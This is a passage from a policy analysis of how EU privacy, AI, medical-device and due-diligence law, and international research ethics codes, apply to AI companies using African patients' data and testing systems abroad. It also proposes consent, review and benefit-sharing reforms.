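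Suppose a company uses the records of 200,000 patients at hospitals in Kenya and Ghana to train a model that diagnoses heart disease, then sells the model to hospitals in Europe. The rules on drug trials don't apply, because nobody gave these patients a drug or changed their treatment, but three European laws might apply.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Whether it covers the African records depends largely on where the company is:

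| Who handles the records | Does the GDPR cover it? |
|---|---|
| A German company trains the model on identifiable records | Yes, even if its computers are in Kenya |
| A US company with no European office trains the model, then sells it in Europe | No |
| A German company trains it on records that a Kenyan hospital has made truly anonymous | No |
| A Kenyan hospital collects the records for its own patients' care | No, but Kenyan law applies |

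The GDPR applies to the German company in the first row even when its patients live outside the EU, because Article 3(1) covers data processing in the context of a company's activities at an office in the EU. A Kenyan patient therefore has the same GDPR rights against that company as a German patient. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite Article 3(1), but they are wrong about this company when they write that the GDPR does not extend to people outside the EU unless a company targets them.

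Those rights are less useful than they sound. The company needs a legal ground for using health data, but explicit consent is only one of several, so some research can go ahead without it. The company may also not have to inform each patient if doing so would take disproportionate effort. A patient in Kisumu who doesn't know that a Berlin company has her records is unlikely to complain to a German regulator.

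Under Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Software that helps diagnose disease generally needs an outside assessor's approval under EU device law, and that requirement also makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act. Article 10 requires the training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative enough of the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and as free of errors as possible.

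All of these standards protect future European patients. A hospital's records can be accurate and representative even if it sold them without asking anyone.

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues also claim that the Act does not require disclosure of where data came from, which is only partly right. Article 10 requires the company's data practices to deal with "the origin of data" and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The company must also describe the origin in the technical file it keeps for assessors and regulators, but it doesn't have to tell the patients or the public. The Act sets no ethical standard for the origin, so the company could write truthfully that nobody had asked the patients for permission and still comply with Article 10.

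The last of the three laws, the Medical Devices Regulation, requires evidence that the model is safe and performs as claimed. If the company tests it on patients in a clinical investigation, the study must respect the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, as van Kolfschooten and colleagues point out. But not every AI device needs such an investigation, and the Helsinki requirement doesn't cover data from health apps, business partners or observational studies. It would not protect the African patients whose old records trained the model.

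Some health products are not subject even to these checks. A period-tracking app that makes no medical claims is usually neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system, although it may collect intimate data.

### Consent to real-world testing

The AI Act requires consent when a company tests an unfinished high-risk system on people in ordinary life. The Act generally does not cover research and development before a product goes on sale, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that it treats real-world testing separately.

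Under Article 60, the company must give a testing plan to the authority in the EU country where the test will take place and get its approval. The test can normally last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions.

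Article 61 requires that participants receive clear information before the test about its purpose and length, any inconvenience, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a prediction to be reversed or ignored. The company must document their consent and give them a copy, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

These rules would protect patients if the company tried its heart model at a hospital in Lyon, but not if it did so in Lagos, because the procedure depends on an authority in an EU country. The AI Act would not stop the company from testing the model in Lagos and then selling it in Lyon. A drug company that did the same would at least have to declare that its Nigerian trial met European ethical requirements.

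The consent rules also don't cover most ordinary product tests in Europe, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 61 probably wouldn't require Facebook to ask for consent if it repeated its Explore test in Slovakia.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier for companies to comply. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legal text, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), matters to the heart model in four ways:

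- **Later start.** The high-risk duties for medical devices, including Article 10, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A model already on sale by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly.
- **Overlapping rules.** By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where companies can skip duties in the AI Act because product laws already give equal protection. Article 10 is among the duties it may limit.
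- **More real-world testing.** Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It now covers medical devices too, and the consent rules come with it. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.
- **Sensitive data.** More companies may now use information such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias in AI systems. They must show that other data would not do, keep the information secure and delete it afterwards.

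The wider testing rules give some patients in Europe a new right to information and consent, in addition to those in device law. None of the amendments sets conditions on how companies obtain data outside the EU.

### Do strict European rules push data collection abroad?

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think that these gaps, together with strict rules inside Europe, encourage "AI ethics dumping", extending the European Commission's old term for exported research. Their argument goes roughly like this:

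1. Developers of medical AI need large amounts of health data.
2. The GDPR, the AI Act and device law make such data harder and more expensive to get in Europe.
3. The same laws do little to control how companies obtain data from people elsewhere.
4. Many African countries have weaker data protection laws or enforce them less.
5. Developers therefore have a reason to collect data in Africa, and stricter European rules strengthen it.

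The paper is strongest on the third step, even after the corrections above, because anyone can check it against the laws. The fifth step is an inference. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues acknowledge that the full extent of the practice is "difficult to trace", because companies keep their data agreements and development methods secret. They name no company that moved its health data collection from Europe to Africa because of European law.

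Most of the examples van Kolfschooten and colleagues give don't directly support their argument. Facebook offered free access to selected websites in over twenty African countries, and Google opened free Wi-Fi hotspots in Lagos. These projects may have given the companies valuable data, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues accept that EU regulation may not have caused them. They also claim that European privacy rules affect where companies run drug trials, but the paper they cite for this is, judging by its title, about Chinese involvement in Kenya's technology sector. The study of European and Californian privacy laws described at the start is better evidence, though it couldn't prove that the laws caused trials to move.

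Developers have other reasons to look for data outside Europe. The paper mentions that European hospitals store records in incompatible formats and that the records' owners are reluctant to share them cheaply. Those problems would remain even if the EU repealed the GDPR. A developer may also legitimately want African data to make a model work for African patients.

Article 10 even creates the opposite incentive, because a company that wants to sell its model in Europe needs data that represent European patients, and records from Kenya and Ghana alone would rarely be enough. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 law that will open more European health records to researchers and companies from 2029, should also make it easier to find data in Europe.

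The incentive probably exists, but nobody has shown that it is large. Regulators could help settle the question. Once Article 10 applies, providers of high-risk systems will have to state in their technical files where the training data came from, and the EU could publish yearly totals by country without revealing trade secrets. If the share from poorer countries rose while European patients remained the main market, the argument would look much stronger. But the patients in Kenya and Ghana deserve protection whatever the company's reason for going there.

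### What large companies must check in their supply chains

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 comes closer to directly protecting people abroad. It requires large companies to check their own work and their suppliers for harm to human rights and the environment. They must try to prevent or end serious harm, help repair damage they have caused, and give affected people a way to complain. The rights it lists include privacy, safe working conditions and a living wage, so it could apply to a data supplier that ignores patients' privacy or to a firm like Sama.

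The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in yearly turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the original. It also covers foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. The duties start in July 2029. Companies can concentrate on the parts of their supply chain where serious harm is most likely, and no longer have to map all of it in detail.

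The EU also dropped a common rule that would have let victims sue. Regulators can still fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but an injured person must rely on a particular country's ordinary law.

Meta is easily large enough for the directive to apply, but a start-up that sells the heart model is not, even if it holds the records of 200,000 people. Exempting small firms is a sensible way to spare them paperwork on ordinary purchases, but size is a poor guide to the risk from medical data, since a company with thirty employees can copy a whole hospital's records in an afternoon.

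### How Europe could protect patients abroad

The most direct remedy that van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest is to copy the drug rule. A company could sell an AI system in Europe only if it had obtained the data ethically, wherever it collected them. The requirement would apply to the US company that the GDPR does not cover, and it would take effect before the product went on sale.

A rule on AI training data would be harder to enforce than the drug rule, which already depends mainly on documents. Inspectors can check a drug trial against its protocol, its list of hospitals and the memories of patients who took part, but companies may merge and resell medical records several times before anyone trains a model on them. The EU could partly address this by requiring the technical file to include each supplier's contract, the ethics committee's decision and the wording of any consent form.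 Inspectors could then phone a sample of the hospitals, which costs far less than visiting them.

Heavy-handed requirements might hurt the people they were meant to protect. If African records brought legal risk and European records didn't, companies would leave Africans out of their data, and their models would work less well in African clinics. The requirements should therefore be short, clear and the same for records from every country.

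The paper also suggests that the EU fund research projects only if they follow European AI ethics guidelines when collecting data abroad, involve local researchers and give local people fair access to the results. A funder could introduce these terms quickly by writing them into its next grant agreement, and enforce them by stopping payments to anyone who breaks them. But they wouldn't affect companies that pay for their own development, which include most of the sponsors in the cases so far.

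Their most ambitious model is the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic material from plants, animals and microbes. A company that wants to study a plant from another country generally needs that country's permission in advance and must agree to share the benefits. The protocol doesn't cover human genetic material, so health data would need a new agreement.

The comparison works well for bargaining power. A government or group of governments might be able to negotiate with a large developer on equal terms, which a single hospital can't do. If governments all insisted on similar minimum terms, they would also limit the auction that London and Zollman feared.

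The Nagoya model works badly for consent because it was designed for resources such as plants, whereas patients should have a say in how their records are used. Under a similar scheme, a health ministry could agree to sell records that patients would have refused to share. The African Academy of Sciences' proposal for tiered consent would handle this better. Patients would choose from a list of possible uses, so someone could agree to research on heart disease but refuse commercial AI training.

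If the heart model earned €10 million a year and the company gave 2% to the people whose records it had used, each of the 200,000 patients would get €1 a year. Finding and paying them would probably cost more than that. Heart scanners for the hospitals would be a better use of the €200,000. Free use of the model might be worth more still, but only in hospitals with the computers to run it and the specialists to act on its results.

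Governments may take years to agree on any of this. For example, when World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the sharing of pathogen samples and benefits to an annex they had not yet negotiated. Funding conditions could take effect long before governments agree.

### Would this impose European rules on other countries?

Critics of territorial extension argue that it lets lawmakers in a rich market write laws for people who never voted for them. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues take this objection seriously and warn that European rules could spread "Western-style" privacy norms to countries with different traditions. A condition on sales is formally voluntary, but a Ghanaian hospital that needs money may have no other buyer for its data.

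Scott answers that Europe would only be taking responsibility for harm that its own companies and customers may cause. The EU already does this in other areas. In 2011 its highest court allowed the EU to charge airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. In 2015 the court held that EU welfare rules covered cattle for the whole journey from Germany to Uzbekistan. After those judgments, it is hard to argue that a condition on patients' records would go too far in principle.

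The EU suspended the airline charge for most long-distance flights because China, the US and other countries objected so strongly. African governments have less power to resist, so it is more important to ask them first.

Much of the objection would disappear if the EU made sales depend on obeying the host country's law. Most African countries now have data protection laws, and the judge in the Worldcoin case found the consent the companies had obtained invalid under Kenyan law. A European regulator that blocked a product built on unlawfully obtained Kenyan data would be supporting Kenya's decision. This would help most where a country has good rules but too few staff to enforce them against a company overseas.

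It wouldn't help in a country without a suitable law, or where the law lets a ministry sell records freely. For those cases the EU would need a minimum standard of its own. That standard should require that an independent committee in the host country reviewed the data collection, and that patients knew about it and could refuse. African regulators and patients' groups should help to write it, because they know better than officials in Brussels which safeguards a busy clinic can provide.

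## Which research ethics rules should bind AI developers abroad

Officials could base much of a minimum standard for AI projects abroad on existing codes for research with people, which agree on many points. But none of these codes binds a private AI company unless a government, funder, journal or ethics committee applies it, and all have gaps that matter for AI.

### What the main codes require

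The best-known code is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which covers medical research on people and on data that identify them. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body founded by WHO and UNESCO in 1949, gives more detail on research in poor areas in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016).

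The TRUST Code of 2018 covers every discipline, not just health. It came out of a project the European Commission funded to combat ethics dumping, and Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2019) reprint it in *A Value-Based Global Code of Conduct to Counter Ethics Dumping*.

| Issue | Declaration of Helsinki | CIOMS | TRUST Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor settings | Research with vulnerable groups must respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit | Research must be "responsive to the health needs or priorities" of the host community | "Local relevance of research is essential" |
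| Comparison groups | The best proven treatment, unless there are sound scientific reasons for less and no added risk of serious or irreversible harm | "An established effective intervention", with exceptions if going without it adds very little risk | No specific rule |
| After the study | Sponsors and researchers must plan ahead for participants who still need a treatment that worked | Continued access for participants, and products for the community "as soon as possible" | Feedback on the findings, and a plan to share benefits from biological materials |
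| Community involvement | Before, during and after the research | In "an early and sustained manner" | "From planning through to post-study feedback and evaluation" |

The CIOMS guidelines leave the old argument over zidovudine unresolved. Read literally, their limit on risk would rule out the placebo groups in those trials. But CIOMS also discusses trials in countries that cannot afford the proven treatment, and calls them controversial but does not forbid them. It tells the host country's ethics committee to get expert advice on whether a placebo would produce results the country needs, and to check that there is a plan for using those results.

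These codes fit AI projects less well than they fit drug trials. The rules on comparison groups protect people from losing a treatment that works, but an AI tool under test usually hasn't been shown to work. The rules also don't cover withholding a warning from the clinician after the software has produced it, as happened in the first Nairobi study. The TRUST Code requires benefit-sharing plans for "biological materials and associated information", which clearly covers blood samples but probably not voice recordings or clinic notes.

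WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) deals with AI directly, though it offers considerations rather than binding rules. It suggests widening the definition of research, which could include developing a commercial product or paying crowdworkers to improve an algorithm. WHO also thinks that a company that buys an AI tool after a study should take over the duties to share benefits and provide access, even if it had no part in the research. This matters because large companies often buy the start-ups that develop such tools.

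### How a code can reach a private company

Governments can write a research ethics code into law, as the EU did when it required clinical studies of medical devices to respect the Declaration of Helsinki. Funders can also require grant recipients to follow one. According to TRUST (2018), the European Commission was the first funder to adopt the TRUST code, which became a mandatory reference document for the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme.

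Journals can refuse papers on ethical grounds. Nature Portfolio, a large scientific publisher, adopted the TRUST Code in 2022 as a framework for international collaborations. In *Handling Ethics Dumping and Neo-Colonial Research*, Teixeira da Silva (2022) suggests publishing ethics approvals and consent documents, without participants' names, alongside each paper so that readers can check them.

None of this works on a company that pays for its own test, publishes no paper and sells a product that needs no approval. Facebook's Explore test fits that description. Several drug companies commented on the TRUST Code during its drafting, but no leading AI developer appears among the companies that commented or in the list of main adopters.

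Governments could reward developers who follow ethical principles. WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* recommends giving them access to public computing power and data. This would probably influence start-ups more than companies with their own data centres.

Companies also review themselves. Nearly every large technology company has an ethics committee, according to WHO, and some companies pay outside committees, which may be run for profit. These committees can be a poor substitute for independent review, but they are faster and protect trade secrets. Internal reviewers may also understand the software better than a hospital committee, but they work for the company that wants to launch the product.

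Facebook pointed to its internal review after the emotional contagion study, but outsiders had no way to judge it. A company that cites its own review should publish who sits on the committee, which tests the committee must review, and how many it has changed or refused. Readers might doubt a committee that had approved 500 tests and refused none.

### Tiered consent and other African proposals

The African Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for Data and Biospecimen Governance in Africa* (2021), written with the African Union's development agency, opposes broad consent for the later use of data and samples, on the grounds that people who give it hand every later decision to the researchers. The Academy would prefer dynamic consent, in which researchers stay in touch with participants and let them oversee how their data are used. Many Africans lack the internet access this requires, so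 the Academy recommends tiered consent for now.

Tiered consent gives people more control but leaves a company with less data. Suppose 100,000 patients fill in a tiered form, and 90,000 allow research on heart disease but only 30,000 allow commercial AI training. The company loses two-thirds of the records it could have used for research. If the patients who agreed are mostly young and live in cities, its model may also work badly for everyone else.

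Dynamic consent would help less with AI than with stored blood. A laboratory can destroy a sample when the donor changes their mind, but WHO warns that data cannot be erased from some AI models. A patient who withdraws can keep their record out of the next model, but the current one has already been trained on it. The patient's first decision therefore matters most, and the consent form should explain this.

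Some supporters of African genomics research accept broad consent if a committee reviews each later use and considers the risks to the community. This saves patients from answering a long list of questions. It could be combined with a tiered form that lets patients decide for themselves about commercial AI training and leave the committee to review academic studies.

The African Academy of Sciences wants funders to keep "a healthy distance" from ethics and consent procedures, because funders need the data and may press researchers to get it. This concern is even stronger with AI developers, who may fund a study mainly to get its data.

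The Academy points out that worries about payment as an undue inducement have often kept African participants from being compensated fairly. It thinks the worry should never arise if researchers obtain proper informed consent. This view supports the narrower reading of the Worldcoin judgment, under which a well-explained payment is acceptable. But the Academy goes slightly too far, because someone who understands a distant risk can still give it too little weight when offered cash today.

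### Would the home country refuse it?

Article 14 of the TRUST Code bars research in poorer places that would be "severely restricted or prohibited in a high-income setting". It allows exceptions for local conditions, such as diseases that are rare in rich countries. The researchers and local stakeholders must agree on the exception and publish their reasons, a policy known as "comply or explain".

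Without the exception, the rule would block some useful studies. Suppose a company wants to test an AI adviser for nurses who look after women in labour. The figures here are invented:

| Who assesses the woman | Dangerous cases missed in Boston | Dangerous cases missed at a remote clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The usual staff | 5% (a doctor) | 20% (a nurse alone) |
| A nurse with the AI adviser | 12% | 12% |

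A committee in Boston should refuse to let a nurse using the software replace the doctor, because together they would miss more than twice as many dangerous cases as the doctor would. The remote clinic is short of doctors, and the same software would prevent two in five of the mistakes made there. Article 14 could allow the study at the clinic because the shortage is a local condition.

But poverty is a local condition too, and if that were enough to justify an exception, the planned Surfaxin trial could have gone ahead. The exception should therefore apply only when, as the zidovudine dispute suggested, the host country needs the answer and no practical design would give participants better care. The company in the example can't station a doctor at every remote clinic, whereas Discovery Laboratories could probably have bought one of the existing drugs for the babies in its comparison group.

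The rule also fails when the home country is too permissive. In Britain, the National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable patient records without explicit consent, and no ethics committee reviewed the project, according to WHO. Both said patients had given implied consent. If DeepMind had then made the same arrangement with a hospital in Ghana, it could truthfully have said that no committee at home had refused it.

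Earlier cases show that a home country's answer and the right answer often differ:

| | Reasonable case for the study | Weak case for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Home country would probably have refused it | African zidovudine trials | Surfaxin and Kano trials |
| Home country would probably have allowed it | Randomised trial in Nairobi | Facebook's Explore test |

The rule still helps decide what a sponsor must explain. If the home country would refuse a study, the sponsor should publish its reasons for running it abroad before anyone enrols. If the home country would allow it, that shows only that the sponsor isn't applying a double standard, and the study still needs a proper review.

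### Which decisions belong to the host country?

Some protections should be the same everywhere. People should know what researchers are testing on them, be able to refuse, and get treatment if the study injures them, and an independent body should check the risks. A government can't reasonably waive these protections for its citizens, because without them the citizens have no real say.

Other questions have no universal answer. People in the host country are better placed to decide which health problems matter most, whether a new clinic is worth more to them than cash, and who should explain a study to villagers. Under Article 8 of the TRUST Code, research should not go ahead if foreign researchers can't find a way to do it that local stakeholders accept. This lets local people veto a study even if a foreign committee has approved it.

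The veto doesn't let leaders volunteer other people. CIOMS insists that researchers always ask for individual consent, however strongly a community supports the project.

It can also be hard to know who speaks for a community. In 2010 *Nature* published a study of the genomes of San people in southern Africa. Several ethics committees had approved it, but the San had not approved publication, according to Teixeira da Silva. The San now have their own code of research ethics, which researchers must follow before studying them.

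Governments can also have conflicts of interest, as Kenya's does over outsourced AI work. Ugwumba reports in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that Nigeria's AI strategy drew on a report by Google, which sells cloud services, that recommended "100% adoption of cloud-first policies". CIOMS wants ethics committees to make community members disclose conflicts of interest. Ministries that approve AI projects should disclose theirs too.

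A lack of expertise also limits local control. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 researchers and start-up staff working on health AI in 13 countries. They described too little training in AI ethics and too much reliance on foreign experts. Most had grants from one Canadian funder, so the sample may not be typical, but the finding fits what Tanzanian committee staff said about their own work. Foreign experts could advise such committees on algorithms without getting a vote.

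### Would strict rules drive useful research away?

The main objection to such rules is that people in poor countries lose out when a sponsor stays at home. They avoid the risk of being exploited by the study, but they also lose the chance that it would find a cheaper treatment. CIOMS accepts part of this argument and tells ethics committees to consider the harm that could result from forgoing the research.

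Some evidence suggests that AI companies do move. Ugwumba reports that Meta secretly moved its content moderation from Nairobi to Accra after workers sued it in Kenya. Moderators can review the same posts from either city, but a study of Kenyan clinics is much harder to move because researchers in Accra would learn about Ghanaian patients and clinics. Strict rules are therefore more likely to drive away moderation and labelling than research into local health care. The sponsor's home country or a group of African countries would need to set the rules for work that moves easily.

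A more serious problem is that compliance costs fall hardest on small projects. If review and translation cost $20,000, that is 0.04% of the budget of a $50 million programme like Horizon 1000, but 20% of the budget of a Kenyan university's $100,000 project. Badly designed rules could leave poor countries with only the research that rich foreigners want to do.

Large sponsors should pay more for ethics review. CIOMS already expects foreign sponsors to help build up ethics review in places that lack it. Large sponsors could pay into a common fund, so that no committee's income depended on approving a particular study. The fund could also make review free for small local projects.

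### Judge an activity by what it does to people

A company can avoid review by calling an experiment a product test. WHO comes closest to fixing this by defining research more widely and suggesting that ethics committees could sort projects by risk. A practical rule would extend beyond health and require independent review of any test that could seriously harm people or that affects many people who can't opt out, whatever the company calls it.

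Facebook would have had to submit its Explore test, and a reviewer could have asked why it included Cambodia during a crackdown on the press. Committees would have more work, which WHO warns could overwhelm them. If a company ran 10,000 tests a year and one in 200 met the threshold, committees would have 50 to review. Since the company would decide which tests to submit, an auditor should check a random sample of the ones it didn't.

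### Review studies in both countries

The Declaration of Helsinki requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve a study. The TRUST Code also calls for host-country approval wherever a committee exists, even if one in the richer country has already agreed. Under these rules, Pfizer would have needed approval from a US committee and a real committee in Nigeria before its trial in Kano. Getting both would probably have delayed the trial until a later epidemic.

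The rule can require excessive review of harmless studies. The interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* lasted about 14 hours in total, and a Swiss ethics committee decided they didn't need its approval. Full review in Switzerland and all 13 of the participants' countries would have required 14 committees. Low-risk studies could instead go through one committee that the others agree to trust, and WHO notes that countries can also set up joint reviews.

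The value of ethics approval depends on the questions the committee asks. WHO describes a committee that considered an AI tool for detecting depression from teenagers' voices. The committee asked who would own the tool and who could use the recordings. WHO adds that the committee could also have asked whether 25 participants were enough.

### Ask separately about the tool and the data

WHO wants researchers to explain the role of AI to participants and to get their agreement before using their data for anything beyond the study, such as training a model. Researchers could do this by asking two separate questions: "May we use this tool during your visit?" and "May we use your records afterwards?" A patient could then accept the tool but refuse later use of their records, or the reverse.

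This would have changed the OpenAI-funded study in Nairobi, where the general consent form covered only data. If each conversation took three minutes, asking patients at all of the roughly 40,000 visits would have taken 2,000 hours of staff time, or about 1.7 hours a day at each of the 15 clinics. Asking each patient only once would have taken less time. Clinics would also need an exception for patients too ill to answer, which an ethics committee should approve in advance.

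### Agree on benefits before the study starts

CIOMS says sponsors should negotiate with the host community and government before a study begins, covering products, prices, royalties and any extra benefits. In such a negotiation, the Chinese villagers who gave blood in 1995 could have asked for much more than the meal and three dollars they received.

Teixeira da Silva cites an agreement that gave Samoa half the royalties from genetic research on its mamala tree, a source of an antiviral drug. But most projects never earn anything. If a project has a 1% chance of earning $10 million, half the royalties are worth $50,000 on average, but the community has a 99% chance of getting nothing. A smaller payment that doesn't depend on success may be better.

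This makes negotiations slower, and communities could still underbid one another without a shared minimum. The product also has to be affordable. WHO notes that the most expensive ChatGPT subscription cost $200 a month in late 2025, which is more than about half the world's people earn in a month.

### Publish results even when they are disappointing

The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to make negative and inconclusive results public, and CIOMS (2016) treats publishing negative findings as part of public accountability. If this requirement were extended to large product tests, Facebook would have had to publish the survey results from its Explore test and the effect on news sites, which Mosseri summarised without figures.

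WHO describes a program that US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study, which the company that sold the program disputed, found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for nearly one in five hospital patients. Hospitals could have learned this earlier if the company had published the results of a proper test before selling the program widely.

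Companies would lose some secrets, and bad results could help people sue them. Companies could keep the design of the software private and wait a year before publishing most results, but they should report serious harm immediately.

### Make compensation survive a contractor's collapse

This rule comes mainly from the Kenyan lawsuits, because the research codes deal with compensation for participants and the people suing were workers. A client could comply by buying an insurance policy that pays workers directly if the contractor goes bankrupt. The policy would also need to cover claims made after the contract ends, since symptoms of trauma can appear late.

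With such an insurance policy, the former Facebook moderators would still have to prove their injuries, but Sama's liquidation would matter much less to them. The premiums would make labelling slightly more expensive. Insurers might charge more for contractors with poor counselling, which would give clients a reason to avoid those contractors.

### Protect labellers who do hazardous work

Labellers are usually not research subjects, but the codes also protect research staff. CIOMS says sponsors should minimise risks to staff, explain those risks and pay adequate compensation for harm. Under Article 19 of the TRUST Code, researchers, local partners and employers should agree on a plan for health risks in advance. If labellers are part of the research workforce, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, these duties should already cover those who work on health research or on projects under the TRUST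 Code. Extending the duties to commercial labelling would require a contract or a law.

OpenAI would then have had to agree with Sama on the details of opting out and counselling before anyone read the first passage. One paid hour of counselling in each 45-hour week would have taken about 270 of the roughly 12,000 hours OpenAI bought. At $12.50 an hour, those hours would have cost about $3,300, plus the counsellor's fee.

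Ugwumba proposes "minimum wage parity between outsourced AI workers and equivalent domestic roles", which a regulator could check. But like the NeurIPS rule, the proposal doesn't specify which country's wages count.
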